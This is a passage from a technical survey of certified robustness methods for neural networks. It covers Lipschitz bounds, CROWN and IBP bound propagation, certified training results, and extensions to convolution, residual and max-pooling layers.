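The dual norm helps explain Fast-Lip's advantage in $\ell_1$. For an $\ell_1$ ball, $L$ is the largest absolute value that any gradient component can reach, so bounding the components one at a time does not loosen the bound. For an $\ell_\infty$ ball, $L$ is the maximum sum of the components' absolute values, and each component may reach its own maximum under a different combination of active neurons. If the only possible gradients were $(5,0)$ and $(0,5)$, the true $L$ would be 5, but Fast-Lip would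 add the two maxima and get 10.

The derivative bounds are looser in deeper networks because, as Weng and colleagues note, more of the neurons in the last layers are unstable. Each unstable neuron widens the intervals for the derivatives, and the following layers multiply the extra width.

Weng and colleagues also compared Fast-Lip with a much older bound, the product of the norms of all the weight matrices. This product is a global Lipschitz constant, valid for every input, and for $\ell_\infty$ it gave radii close to zero. For $\ell_2$, it gave larger radii than Fast-Lip on two of the deeper networks, MNIST $4\times[1024]$ and CIFAR-10 $6\times[2048]$, although Weng and colleagues concluded that Fast-Lip outperforms it. On the MNIST network, the product certified an average radius of 0.177 and Fast-Lip only 0.065. When the rival was the least likely class, the product's 0.237 even exceeded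 Fast-Lin's 0.207.

*RecurJac* (Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh, 2018) improves on earlier methods by using the fact that the sign of some derivatives inside the network is already certain. If the output can only rise with a hidden neuron's activation, then the worst state of that neuron depends only on the sign of the weight before it. RecurJac fixes the neuron in that state and merges the two neighbouring weight matrices, which leaves a shallower network to bound. It applies this step recursively, and it also handles smooth activation functions such as tanh. RecurJac increases the amount of computation by at most a factor equal to the number of layers.

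Their second improvement replaces the single constant $L$ with one for each distance from the centre. If $L(t)$ is valid in the ball of radius $t$, then the margin stays positive within any radius $R$ for which

$$\int_0^R L(t)\,dt<g(x_0).$$

In the example, $L(t)$ is 7 up to $t=2/9$ and 41 from there to $1/3$. The margin of 6 is used up at

$$R=\frac29+\frac{6-14/9}{41}\approx0.331.$$

This change alone raises Fast-Lip's radius from 0.222 to 0.331, close to the exact 0.341. Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh evaluated $L$ at 30 distances and replaced the integral with a sum that is never smaller, so the radius remains certified.

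Shi, Wang and colleagues (2022) brought the gradient back into linear bound propagation in *Efficiently Computing Local Lipschitz Constants of Neural Networks via Bound Propagation*. They treat the gradient calculation as an extension of the network and run a backward pass through both. The new nonlinear operation is the product of a derivative $J\in[L,U]$ and a switch whose value between 0 and 1 is uncertain. When $J$ may have either sign, RecurJac bounds this product by two constants, while the newer method uses two sloping lines. For $J\in[-1.5,1.5]$, the constants are 3 apart and the lines are 1.5 apart.

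On a three-layer MNIST network, the average bound on the local Lipschitz constant was 1,091 with RecurJac and 688 with sloping linear bounds. Splitting unstable neurons into cases for up to a minute reduced the average to 397. A smaller bound gives a larger certified radius, since the two are inversely proportional.

Bounds on the gradient are useful for more than robustness. Shi and colleagues took a network that predicts whether a person has a high income and checked whether its score rises with each feature while the others stay fixed. For weekly working hours, they proved this for 98 of 100 people, compared with 95 using RecurJac. For age, they proved it for 40, compared with 32. CROWN's bounds on the output alone could not show whether the score always rises, because a function can rise and fall within narrow limits.

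### Certified radii and attack radii

Zhang and colleagues evaluated CROWN on the same networks, images and randomly chosen rival classes as in the Fast-Lin experiments. The table compares the average certified $\ell_\infty$ radii with the average distortion of the adversarial examples found by an attack.

| Network | Fast-Lin | CROWN | Gain | Attack | Attack ÷ CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST $2\times[1024]$ | 0.0308 | 0.0335 | 9% | 0.129 | 3.9 |
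| MNIST $3\times[1024]$ | 0.0222 | 0.0258 | 16% | 0.148 | 5.8 |
| MNIST $4\times[1024]$ | 0.00823 | 0.00997 | 21% | 0.130 | 13 |
| CIFAR-10 $5\times[2048]$ | 0.00170 | 0.00212 | 25% | 0.0235 | 11 |
| CIFAR-10 $6\times[2048]$ | 0.00090 | 0.00114 | 27% | 0.0187 | 16 |
| CIFAR-10 $7\times[1024]$ | 0.00134 | 0.00169 | 26% | 0.0218 | 13 |

The adaptive slope helped more in the deeper networks, where better intermediate bounds in one layer also improve the lines in the next. It took longer, for example 3.6 seconds per image instead of 1.5 on MNIST $4\times[1024]$. The resulting radii were still small. With pixel values from 0 to 1, one step of an 8-bit image is $1/255$, or about 0.0039, and the average certified radius for CIFAR-10 $7\times[1024]$ is less than half of that.

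A wide gap between the certified radius and the attack radius may mean that the certificate is loose, that the attack missed a closer adversarial example, or both. On the tiny $2\times[20]$ network, where the exact radius is known, the attack radius was within 4% of it, so nearly all of the gap was due to the loose certificate.

No exact values exist for the larger networks, but CROWN's bounds probably became looser as depth increased. Between $2\times[1024]$ and $4\times[1024]$, its certified radius fell by 70%, while the radius found by the attack hardly changed. If the deeper network were really three times as fragile, the attack should have found closer adversarial examples. It is therefore risky to compare the robustness of two networks by their certified radii alone.

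Such a comparison is conclusive if one network's certified radius exceeds the other's attack radius. Weng and colleagues trained a $3\times[1024]$ network on adversarial examples with distortions of up to 0.3, which reduced its accuracy from 98.5% to 97.3%. Against the second most likely class, Fast-Lin's average radius rose from 0.018 to 0.147. Attacks on the ordinary network had succeeded at an average distortion of 0.104, so the new network was provably more robust on average. A second defence, defensive distillation, raised the certified radius only to 0.027. That is well below 0.104, so the increase might mean that the network became easier to certify rather than harder to attack.

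### Verified accuracy at a fixed radius

Researchers now usually fix $\epsilon$ in advance and report verified accuracy. This is the percentage of all test inputs that the network classifies correctly and for which the verifier proves that no perturbation within $\epsilon$ changes the prediction. Kern and colleagues' test at 8/255, described earlier, also counted certified images at one radius.

Testing at a fixed radius takes only one test per image instead of a search, which leaves more time to tighten the bound. It also suits applications where the size of the expected disturbance is known. A misclassified image counts as a failure, whereas the average radii reported in 2018 excluded such images.

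An average radius can also hide large differences between images. Two images with radii of 0.001 and 0.199 have the same average radius as two with radii of 0.1, but which pair has the higher verified accuracy depends on $\epsilon$. At $\epsilon=0.05$, verified accuracy is 50% for the first pair and 100% for the second. At $\epsilon=0.15$, it is still 50% for the first pair but zero for the second. With the individual radii, a reader can calculate a guaranteed verified accuracy for any $\epsilon$ as the fraction of images that are correctly classified and have a radius of at least $\epsilon$.

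Attacks give an upper limit on the share of robust predictions, to go with the verifier's lower limit. Suppose a network misclassifies 5 of 100 images, an attack within $\epsilon$ succeeds on another 30, and the verifier certifies 40. The true share is then between 40% and 65%, and the remaining 25 images are undecided. A tighter bound or a stronger attack could resolve some of them.

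## Choosing how to compute the intermediate bounds

Most of CROWN's computation goes into the intermediate bounds, but its soundness proof requires only that each neuron's value stays between $l$ and $u$. Any sound method can therefore supply $l$ and $u$. Xu and colleagues compare IBP, backward mode and forward mode, which carries linear functions from the input towards the output. A verifier can also use one method for the intermediate bounds and another for the output.

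### Forward mode

For every layer, forward mode stores a lower and an upper linear function of the network's input $x$. If $\phi$ is the vector of a layer's outputs, then

$$\underline A\,x+\underline d\ \le\ \phi(x)\ \le\ \overline A\,x+\overline d$$

for every $x$ in the input set. At the input itself, $\phi=x$, so both matrices are the identity and both constants are zero.

Suppose the next layer computes $v=W\phi+b$. Let $W^+$ contain the positive entries of $W$ and $W^-$ the negative ones, with zeros elsewhere. The lower bound on $v$ is

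$$v\ \ge\ (W^+\underline A+W^-\overline A)\,x+W^+\underline d+W^-\overline d+b,$$

and the upper bound swaps the two linear functions. This is the IBP rule with linear functions in place of numbers.

At an activation, forward mode first concretizes each neuron's lower and upper functions to get $l$ and $u$, which determine the lines that bound the activation. If the lower line $s^Lv+t^L$ has a nonnegative slope, substituting the lower function of $v$ for $v$ gives a lower function of $\sigma(v)$. Likewise, if the upper line has a nonnegative slope, substituting the upper function gives an upper function of $\sigma(v)$. If either line has a negative slope, forward mode substitutes the opposite function.

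We can now repeat the calculation for the example network at radius 2, with lower slopes of 0. Up to the second layer, forward mode gives the same linear functions as backward mode, so $y_1\in[-36,28]$ and $y_2\in[0,24.29]$. For the output $f=-2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(y_1)+\mathrm{ReLU}(y_2)$, it combines

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(y_1)\le\tfrac{7}{16}(y_1+36)\le\tfrac{7}{16}\big(\tfrac{14}{3}x_1+\tfrac73x_2+\tfrac{143}{3}\big)\quad\text{and}\quad\mathrm{ReLU}(y_2)\ge0.$$

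The result is

$$f(x)\ \ge\ -\tfrac{49}{12}x_1-\tfrac{49}{24}x_2-\tfrac{1001}{24},$$

whose minimum over the square is $-56$, at $(2,3)$. The upper bound is 24.29. Forward mode therefore gives $[-56,24.29]$, compared with $[-56,32]$ for IBP and $[-42,24.29]$ for backward mode.

The lower bound becomes looser at the second weight matrix. $\mathrm{ReLU}(z_1)$ enters $y_1$ with weight 4 and $y_2$ with weight 2. The upper function for $y_1$ uses the upper line of $z_1$, while the lower function for $y_2$ uses the lower line, which is zero. The two contributions therefore no longer partly cancel at the output, where $-3.5$ multiplies the upper line and 2 multiplies zero. Backward mode keeps this cancellation, which accounts for the whole difference of 14 between $-56$ and $-42$ at $(2,3)$.

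When both modes use the same relaxation lines, backward mode is never looser than forward mode. Forward mode may combine a neuron's lower function in one place with its upper function in another, which can only loosen the bounds.

### Combining the modes

The hybrid methods run the backward pass only from the output. IBP+backward, also called CROWN-IBP, takes the intermediate bounds from IBP, and forward+backward takes them from forward mode. The table compares all five options on the example network.

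| Intermediate bounds | Output bound | Output range at radius 2 | Lower bound at radius 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | IBP | $[-56,\,32]$ | $-5.5$ |
| Forward | Forward | $[-56,\,24.29]$ | 1.7 |
| IBP | Backward | $[-42,\,24.29]$ | $-1.93$ |
| Forward | Backward | $[-42,\,24.29]$ | 1.7 |
| Backward | Backward | $[-42,\,24.29]$ | 1.7 |

At radius 2, all of the improvement in the lower bound comes from the final backward pass. IBP happens to give the same interval for $y_1$ as the methods that use more computation, so their extra computation on the hidden layers doesn't improve the bound.

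At radius 0.3, the intermediate bounds matter more. Both neurons in the first layer are always on, so $y_1=14x_1-4x_2$ exactly, and forward and backward mode both give its true range, $[-9.4,1.4]$. IBP gives the wider interval $[-11.8,3.8]$, which raises the upper line of $y_1$ enough to make the output bound negative. IBP+backward can certify this network up to a radius of about 0.261, compared with 0.215 for IBP and 0.340 for full CROWN.

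The final backward pass also helped on Xu and colleagues' normally trained Transformer. Forward+backward certified 65.0% of test sentences against one synonym replacement and 38.7% against six, compared with 60.6% and 35.0% for forward mode alone and 0.6% for IBP. Both linear methods use the same intermediate bounds, so the gain of about 4 percentage points comes entirely from the final backward pass.

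### Computation and memory

Let $r$ be the amount of computation in one ordinary pass through the network, $D_x$ the number of inputs that can vary, $D_y$ the number of outputs, and $N$ the number of neurons that need bounds.

- **IBP** costs $O(r)$. It can compute each layer's bounds as $W\frac{l+u}{2}+b\pm|W|\frac{u-l}{2}$, which takes two matrix-vector products instead of one.
- **Forward mode** costs $O(D_xr)$. Each neuron has a coefficient for every varying input, so each operation of the network acts on about $D_x$ numbers instead of one. The intermediate bounds need no further passes.
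- **IBP+backward** costs $O(D_yr)$. Moving one row of coefficients back through the network takes about as long as calculating a gradient, which is $O(r)$, and there is one row for each output.
- **Forward+backward** costs $O((D_x+D_y)\,r)$, the sum of a forward calculation and a final backward pass.
- **Fully backward mode** costs $O(Nr)$, because every hidden neuron needs its own row. For $m$ layers of $n$ neurons, $r$ is about $mn^2$ and $N$ about $mn$, which gives the $O(m^2n^3)$ derived earlier.

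For a CIFAR-10 classifier with 3,072 inputs, 100,000 hidden neurons and ten outputs, IBP takes the compute of about two passes, IBP+backward a few tens, forward mode several thousand, and fully backward mode up to the order of 100,000.

Memory grows in a similar way. According to auto_LiRPA's *API Usage*, forward mode stores an array of coefficients for each of the lower and upper bounds, and each array's size is the number of varying inputs times the size of the layer. For a layer with 64 feature maps of $32\times32$ values, or 65,536 neurons, forward mode needs about 1.6 GB per image at four bytes per number. A backward pass from ten outputs needs 2.6 MB for each set of coefficients. A backward pass from all the neurons of one such layer to another needs 17 GB if the program processes all the rows at once.

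These sizes are a practical obstacle. In *Towards Evaluating and Training Verifiably Robust Neural Networks*, Lyu, Guo and colleagues report that CROWN used more than 12 GB to verify a single CIFAR-10 image on a small four-layer convolutional network. They propose a relaxed version, linear bound propagation (LBP), which computes linear bounds layer by layer. Its computation and memory grow linearly with network size.

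### Matching the mode to the network

A backward pass from the output suits an image classifier with thousands of varying pixels and a few classes. Backward mode usually gives the best result for the hidden layers too, if there is enough time and memory. IBP can be used there instead and takes less computation, but its intervals tend to widen from layer to layer, so IBP+backward can give very loose bounds on a deep network with ordinary training.

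Forward mode is attractive when few inputs vary. If only brightness and contrast vary, $D_x=2$, however many pixels the image has. Xu and colleagues also suggest it for generative models, which can turn a short input vector into an entire image. A backward pass through such a network would need a row for every output pixel.

A program can also use several methods in turn. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, ran IBP, CROWN-IBP and CROWN on their test images, using a slower method only on images for which the faster ones had proved nothing.

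The same idea works for individual neurons. auto_LiRPA can use bounds from an earlier calculation to identify the stable ReLUs, then recompute bounds only for the unstable ones. In the example at radius 0.3, IBP proves that three of the four hidden neurons are always on. A backward pass for $y_1$ alone then raises the output bound from $-1.93$ to 1.7. The library can also keep the tighter of the old and new bounds, which is sound because the neuron's value lies in both intervals.

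Its "dynamic forward" mode addresses the lost cancellation differently, by allowing new input variables at nonlinear operations. If $\mathrm{ReLU}(z_1)$ had its own variable in the example, its effects through $y_1$ and $y_2$ could still partly cancel at the output. However, the added variables lengthen the row of coefficients for every later neuron.

### CROWN-IBP and certified training

The choice of mode matters most in certified training, which uses the bounds to train networks that are easier to certify. For an image of class $y$, let $m_i$ be the margin over class $i$, with $m_y=0$. The usual training loss, cross-entropy, is

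$$L=\log\sum_i e^{-m_i}.$$

The loss falls when any margin rises, so replacing each margin with a sound lower bound $\underline m_i$ gives an upper bound on the loss over the whole ball. Training adjusts the weights to reduce this upper bound. It must recalculate the bounds for every image at every step, so fully backward mode requires too much computation for large networks.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks*, report that earlier training methods based on linear relaxations could increase training time by a factor of hundreds. IBP is fast enough, but its intervals are so wide at the beginning that training can become unstable or diverge. CROWN-IBP adds a backward pass from the margins, which makes the bounds tighter when training most needs it. The method uses a weighted average,

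$$\underline m=(1-\beta)\,\underline m_{\text{IBP}}+\beta\,\underline m_{\text{CROWN-IBP}},$$

which is itself a sound lower bound because both parts are.

In most of their experiments, Zhang, Chen and colleagues reduced $\beta$ from 1 to 0 as they increased the training radius, so training ended with IBP alone. They had noticed that training on linear relaxations kept the weights small or shrank them at large radii, and suspected that this limited what the network could learn. For CIFAR-10 at the small radius of $2/255$, they kept $\beta=1$ throughout. With the same loss settings, CROWN-IBP reached a verified accuracy of 54.0%, compared with 44.8% for IBP, and an accuracy on unaltered images of 71.5%, compared with 61.5%.

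### Loss fusion

CROWN-IBP still needs one row per class. This is manageable for the ten classes of CIFAR-10 but expensive for Tiny ImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 classes. Xu and colleagues therefore proposed loss fusion, which treats the loss as part of the network. The output is then the single number

$$S=\sum_i e^{-m_i},$$

so $D_y=1$ and the cost of IBP+backward falls to $O(r)$, the same order as an ordinary pass.

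The backward calculation starts by placing a chord above each exponential, using IBP bounds on the margins. It then continues with one row and ends with an upper bound $\overline S$. Because the logarithm is an increasing function, $\log\overline S$ is an upper limit on the loss. If both calculations use the same margin bounds, Theorem 3 of Xu and colleagues states that

$$\max_x L\ \le\ \log\overline S\ \le\ \log\sum_i e^{-\underline m_i}.$$

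The paper's main text calls the bound on $S$ a lower bound, but the inequality requires an upper bound, which the proof in the appendix uses. A lower bound could be far below the maximum of $S$, so it would not limit the worst-case loss.

In practice, the condition about equal margin bounds does not hold for a comparison with CROWN-IBP, as Xu and colleagues point out. Loss fusion draws its chords from IBP's margin bounds, whereas CROWN-IBP without fusion inserts the tighter bounds from its backward pass directly into the loss. The difference can be large. For the example network at radius 0.3, with one rival class, the upper limits are:

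| Calculation | Upper limit on the loss |
|---|---|
| IBP | 5.50 |
| IBP+backward with loss fusion | 5.24 |
| IBP+backward without loss fusion | 2.07 |
| True maximum | 0.17 |

The chord for $e^{-m}$ must cover IBP's entire margin interval, $[-5.5,9.9]$, and lies far above the exponential over most of it. Fusion saves almost no computation in return when there is only one rival class, but with hundreds of classes it can save enough to make training possible.

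In 2020, Xu and colleagues measured the saving on four graphics cards. For a ResNeXt, a type of convolutional network, one pass through the CIFAR-10 training images took 132.7 seconds without fusion and 55.8 seconds with it. IBP took 32.4 seconds and ordinary training 14.8. Fusion cut memory use from 43.7 GB to 18.6 GB. On Tiny ImageNet, training without fusion ran out of memory at the standard batch size of 100 images. It ran with 12 images per batch, but one pass took 5,581 seconds. With fusion and 500 images per batch, one pass took 119 seconds.

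This made training possible on a reduced version of ImageNet with 1,000 classes, although the resulting network had a verified accuracy of only 8.7% at radius $1/255$. On CIFAR-10 at $8/255$, the best network reached a verified accuracy of 33.4%, compared with 30.4% for the same architecture trained with IBP.

### What certified training uses now

The leading methods for ReLU networks and $\ell_\infty$ balls now train with a combination of IBP and adversarial examples instead of a sound bound alone, then use a complete verifier to prove robustness after training. The training loss therefore doesn't have to be an upper bound on the true worst-case loss, as long as it produces a network that the verifier can handle.

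SABR finds an adversarial example and applies IBP to a small box around it instead of the full ball. MTL-IBP computes one loss from the adversarial example and another from IBP on the full ball, and minimizes the average

$$(1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{adv}}+\alpha\,L_{\text{IBP}}.$$

A larger $\alpha$ makes the network easier to certify but usually lowers its accuracy on unaltered images. CC-IBP takes a similar average of the margins before calculating the loss.

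IBP's bounds are the loosest but the most useful for training. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, attributes their success to smoothness and continuity. Gradient-based training changes the weights in small steps, and IBP's bounds change continuously with the weights. CROWN's adaptive slope can switch from 0 to 1 when $u$ passes $|l|$, which can make the output bound jump.

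De Palma improves these methods further by distillation, in which one network is trained to imitate another. The teacher is trained only on adversarial examples. On CIFAR-10 it classified 88.2% of unaltered images correctly, but a complete verifier could certify only 1.2% of 500 test images at $2/255$. The student is trained to produce values similar to the teacher's in its last hidden layer, while the CC-IBP loss keeps it verifiable. The table compares the resulting method, CC-Dist, with the 2019 results of Zhang, Chen and colleagues on CIFAR-10.

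| Method | Accuracy, $2/255$ | Verified accuracy, $2/255$ | Accuracy, $8/255$ | Verified accuracy, $8/255$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP, 2019 | 61.5% | 44.8% | 40.6% | 28.8% |
| CROWN-IBP, 2019 | 71.5% | 54.0% | 46.0% | 33.1% |
| CC-IBP, 2026 | 79.8% | 63.5% | 54.1% | 34.9% |
| CC-Dist, 2026 | 81.6% | 64.4% | 55.2% | 35.1% |

Not all of the improvement is due to the training loss. The 2019 figures use IBP or CROWN-IBP for the final proofs, while De Palma allowed a complete verifier up to 600 seconds per image. The network architectures also differ. Even so, verified accuracy at the larger radius has risen by only 2 percentage points since CROWN-IBP. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) also keeps plain IBP for the certified part of its loss.

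Kaulen and colleagues suspected that poor tuning had disadvantaged the older methods. They gave IBP, CROWN-IBP, SABR and MTL-IBP the same budget of 300 training runs per benchmark and compared the best trade-offs between accuracy and verified accuracy. SABR and MTL-IBP were ahead on CIFAR-10 at $2/255$ and on Tiny ImageNet. On CIFAR-10 at $8/255$, each of the four methods was best for some trade-off, and the differences were small. Like many earlier researchers, they tuned the settings on the test images. When they repeated the CIFAR-10 experiments with separate images for tuning, the results were worse throughout, so published figures probably overstate how well such networks perform on new images.

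CROWN-IBP was trained on CIFAR-10 without loss fusion because the results were generally better that way. The best final value of $\beta$ was high at radius $2/255$ and close to zero at $8/255$, in line with the choices made in 2019. The backward pass is therefore still useful for training at small radii, but at larger ones it helps mainly in the early stages.

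## Convolution, pooling and residual layers

The 2018 versions of Fast-Lin and CROWN handle only fully connected layers. Most image classifiers also contain convolutions, and many contain batch normalization, residual blocks or pooling. *CNN-Cert* (Boopathy, Weng and colleagues, 2018) extended the backward pass to all of these.

In a convolutional layer, each neuron depends only on a small window of the previous layer, and neurons at different positions share one small set of weights, called a filter. With a one-dimensional input and a filter $w$ of width $k$, the neuron at position $x$ computes

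$$v_x=\sum_{i=0}^{k-1}w_i\,\phi_{x+i}+b.$$

Convolution is linear, so a verifier could represent a convolutional layer as an ordinary weight matrix and run CROWN unchanged, but most of the matrix would be zeros. Five $3\times3$ filters on an MNIST image of $28\times28$ pixels produce 3,380 neurons, so the matrix has about 2.65 million entries. Only 30,420 of them are nonzero, and these repeat the same 45 weights.

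### Coefficients as filters

CNN-Cert stores only the coefficients inside each neuron's window. Suppose a second-layer neuron has the filter $w$. The backward pass chooses a line for each activation in the window and multiplies the weight by the line's slope, which gives $a_{x,i}=w_i\,s_{x+i}$. If the first layer has the filter $p$, the coefficient on the input at position $x+t$ is

$$\sum_{i+j=t}a_{x,i}\,p_j.$$

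The result is another, wider filter. For example, $a=(2,-1)$ and $p=(3,1)$ give $(6,-1,-1)$. The middle input reaches the neuron along two paths, with effects of $2\cdot1$ and $-1\cdot3$, so its coefficient is their sum, $-1$, as in the matrix version.

The slopes differ from neuron to neuron, so the coefficients $a_{x,i}$ depend on the position $x$ even though the weights $w_i$ do not. CNN-Cert therefore stores a separate small filter for every neuron.

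Each step back through a $k\times k$ filter widens the window by $k-1$, so its width after $j$ layers is $j(k-1)+1$. For $3\times3$ filters the widths are 3, 5, 7 and so on. With a stride of 2, where the filter shifts two positions at a time, the widths are 3, 7, 15 and 31, so four layers are enough to cover an MNIST image.

Between two layers that each have 64 feature maps of $32\times32$ values, the full coefficient matrix takes 17 GB, as calculated earlier. With $3\times3$ filters, storing only the windows takes about 0.15 GB after one step and 2 GB after five.

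The saving is mainly in the intermediate bounds. If the last layer is fully connected, the margin row's window covers the whole image from the start of the backward pass.

### When the advantage shrinks

Let $r$ be the side of the image, $m$ the number of layers, $k$ the filter width and $n$ the number of filters per layer. Expanded into matrices, each layer has about $r^2n$ neurons, so one matrix product takes about $r^6n^3$ multiplications and the whole calculation $O(r^6m^2n^3)$. Boopathy and colleagues give $O(r^2m^6k^4n^3)$ for CNN-Cert. The expanded version therefore takes more computation by a factor of

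$$\frac{r^6m^2n^3}{r^2m^6k^4n^3}=\Big(\frac{r}{mk}\Big)^4.$$

The product $mk$ is roughly the width of the largest window, so the advantage disappears once the windows are about as wide as the image. Ignoring constants, the factor for $r=28$ and $k=3$ is about 30 with four layers, 1.9 with eight and less than 1 with ten.

The exponent of 6 on $m$ looks higher than necessary. After $j$ steps, a window has about $j^2k^2$ positions with $n$ coefficients each, and the next filter spreads each coefficient over $k^2$ positions and $n$ feature maps. Summing over all neurons, steps and layers gives $O(r^2m^4k^4n^3)$. The factor becomes $m^6$ if the program pairs every position in the old window with every position in the new one, including pairs that the filter doesn't connect.

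Boopathy and colleagues compared their method's running times with those of two versions of Fast-Lin on the expanded network. One version used ordinary matrices, and the other used sparse matrices, which omit the zeros. The table gives the results for MNIST and $\ell_\infty$ balls.

| Network | CNN-Cert, time per image | Speed-up over ordinary Fast-Lin | Speed-up over sparse Fast-Lin |
|---|---|---|---|
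| 3 layers, 5 filters | 0.25 s | 15.9 | 9.4 |
| 6 layers, 5 filters | 4.7 s | 5.5 | 2.1 |
| 8 layers, 5 filters | 13.7 s | 3.4 | 1.2 |
| 8 layers, 20 filters | 422 s | not given | 0.6 |

The speed-up falls with depth, as the formula predicts. On the largest network, sparse Fast-Lin was faster than CNN-Cert, so a general routine that skips zeros can run faster than this implementation of the convolutional form.

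### The 2018 radii

Most of the published averages cover only 10 random test images per network, because the slower methods could not process more. For two networks, Boopathy and colleagues repeated the test with 100 images and found similar radii. These are the $\ell_\infty$ results for a four-layer MNIST network with five filters per layer:

| Method | Average radius | Time per image |
|---|---|---|
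| CNN-Cert with adaptive slopes | 0.0491 | 2.33 s |
| Fast-Lin | 0.0406 | 9.03 s |
| Dual linear program | 0.0456 | 853 s |
| Attack | 0.149 | not given |

The larger radius comes from the adaptive slope. With Fast-Lin's parallel lines, CNN-Cert also certified 0.0406, because storing the coefficients differently does not change the bound. On an eight-layer network, CNN-Cert and CROWN with the same lines both certified 0.0237, but CNN-Cert took 18 seconds and CROWN took 208.

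The dual linear program should give a radius at least as large as CNN-Cert's if both use the same intermediate bounds, so it presumably started from looser bounds. The times are only rough, since CNN-Cert took 2.33 seconds for the $\ell_\infty$ ball but 0.88 seconds for the $\ell_2$ ball on the same network, although the norm changes only the short concretization step.

On a seven-layer Tiny ImageNet network, CNN-Cert needed more than 5,000 seconds per image and certified an average $\ell_\infty$ radius of 0.0003, less than a tenth of one brightness step in an 8-bit image.

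### Batch normalization

Batch normalization rescales and shifts a layer's values. After training, it computes

$$\phi'=\gamma_{\text{bn}}\,\frac{\phi-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\varepsilon}}+\beta_{\text{bn}},$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are a mean and a variance stored during training, $\gamma_{\text{bn}}$ and $\beta_{\text{bn}}$ are learned constants, and $\varepsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Everything except $\phi$ is fixed, so this is an exact linear layer. The backward pass multiplies each coefficient by $\gamma_{\text{bn}}/\sqrt{\sigma^2+\varepsilon}$ and adds the shift to the constant. A program can also merge the layer with the convolution before it. During training, by contrast, $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ depend on the current batch of images, so the layer is not linear in its input.

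Batch normalization adds no relaxation error of its own, but the four-layer network trained with it had a certified radius of 0.0105, compared with 0.0492 without it. The attack radius also fell, from 0.149 to 0.079. The network with batch normalization has different weights, which may have made it easier to attack. But the certified radius fell by 79%, more than the 47% fall in the attack radius, so the bounds are probably looser as well.

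### Residual blocks

A residual block adds its own input $x$ to the result of two convolutions:

$$h=V*x+b,\qquad y=W*\sigma(h)+b'+x,$$

where $*$ stands for convolution. Going back through $W$ and the activation gives a lower bound $A*h+B+x$, in which $A$ contains the weights multiplied by the slopes of the chosen lines. Substituting $h$ gives

$$y\ \ge\ (A*V+I)*x+A*b+B.$$

The identity $I$ comes from the direct path from $x$ to $y$. The upper bound has the same form but uses the other lines. A longer backward pass propagates a coefficient on $y$ along both paths and adds the results at $x$. The same addition works for branches in general.

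It is important to add the paths before concretization. Take a block with $y=x-\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ and $x\in[-1,1]$. The upper line of the ReLU is $\tfrac12(x+1)$, so

$$y\ \ge\ x-\tfrac12(x+1)=\tfrac12x-\tfrac12\ \ge\ -1,$$

which is the true minimum. Bounding the two paths separately would give $-1-1=-2$.

Boopathy and colleagues tested MNIST networks with two to five residual blocks. With two blocks, the average certified $\ell_\infty$ radius was 0.0197 and the attack radius was 0.0348, an unusually small gap. With four blocks, the radii were 0.0166 and 0.0676. The adaptive slope helped on the networks with two to four blocks, but on the five-block network it certified smaller radii than Fast-Lin's parallel lines for two of the three norms. For $\ell_1$ balls, it certified a radius of 0.0525, compared with 0.0756 for the parallel lines.

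### The max-pooling bound

Pooling layers shrink a feature map by combining small groups of neighbouring values, often $2\times2$ squares. Average pooling is linear and needs no relaxation. Max-pooling keeps the largest value in each group, so its relaxation needs two linear functions of the values in the group, one that bounds the maximum from above and one that bounds it from below.

Let the inputs be $x_i\in[l_i,u_i]$. An input whose upper bound is no higher than another's lower bound never has to supply the maximum, so CNN-Cert discards it first. For the remaining inputs, the highest lower bound is below the lowest upper bound. The upper function is

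$$U(x)=\sum_i\frac{u_i-\gamma}{u_i-l_i}\,(x_i-l_i)+\gamma.$$

To find $\gamma$, CNN-Cert first computes

$$\gamma_0=\frac{\sum_i\frac{u_i}{u_i-l_i}-1}{\sum_i\frac{1}{u_i-l_i}},$$

the value for which the coefficients add up to 1. If $\gamma_0$ lies between the highest lower bound and the lowest upper bound, then $\gamma=\gamma_0$. Otherwise $\gamma$ is the nearer of these two limits.

To prove that $U$ is sound, it is enough to check the corners of the box. The maximum is a convex function and $U$ is linear, so the difference $\max_i x_i-U(x)$ is convex and reaches its largest value at a corner. There are two kinds of corner:

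- If every input is at its lower end, $U=\gamma$, which is at least the highest lower bound.
- If some inputs are at their upper ends, each of them adds $u_i-\gamma\ge0$ to $\gamma$. So $U$ is at least the largest of these $u_i$, which is the maximum at that corner.

The proof uses only the limits on $\gamma$, so every value between them gives a sound bound.

For two inputs in $[0,4]$ and $[1,3]$,

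$$\gamma_0=\frac{\frac44+\frac32-1}{\frac14+\frac12}=2,$$

which lies between 1 and 3, so $U=0.5x_1+0.5x_2+1.5$. At the corners $(4,1)$ and $(0,3)$ this equals the true maximum. At $(0,1)$ and $(4,3)$ it is 1 too high.

An appendix to the paper derives the lower function, which has the same coefficients $c_i=(u_i-\gamma)/(u_i-l_i)$. With $G=\sum_ic_i$,

$$L(x)=\sum_ic_i\,(x_i-\eta)+\eta,$$

where $\eta$ is the lowest lower bound if $G<1$ and the highest upper bound if $G>1$. If $G=1$, $\eta$ cancels out. Let $M$ be the true maximum. Since $x_i\le M$ for every $i$,

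$$L(x)\ \le\ G(M-\eta)+\eta\ =\ M+(G-1)(M-\eta).$$

The last term is never positive, because $M\ge\eta$ if $G<1$ and $M\le\eta$ if $G>1$. In the example $G=1$, so $L=0.5x_1+0.5x_2$, which is the average of the two inputs and can't exceed their maximum.

### Better functions for max-pooling

*Certifying Robustness of Convolutional Neural Networks with Tight Linear Approximation* (Xiao, Bai and colleagues, 2022) presents Ti-Lin, a tool that bounds the maximum with the linear functions that leave the smallest volume around it. As with the area under a line, the volume under a linear function over a box depends only on the function's height at the midpoint. The best lower bound is therefore the input with the highest midpoint, since a weighted average of the inputs can be no higher there.

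Let $u_i$ and $u_j$ be the two highest upper bounds. The midpoint lies halfway between the corner where only $x_i$ is at its upper end and the opposite corner. The maximum is $u_i$ at the first corner and $u_j$ at the second, so no sound upper linear function can be lower than $(u_i+u_j)/2$ at the midpoint. Ti-Lin's upper function reaches this limit.

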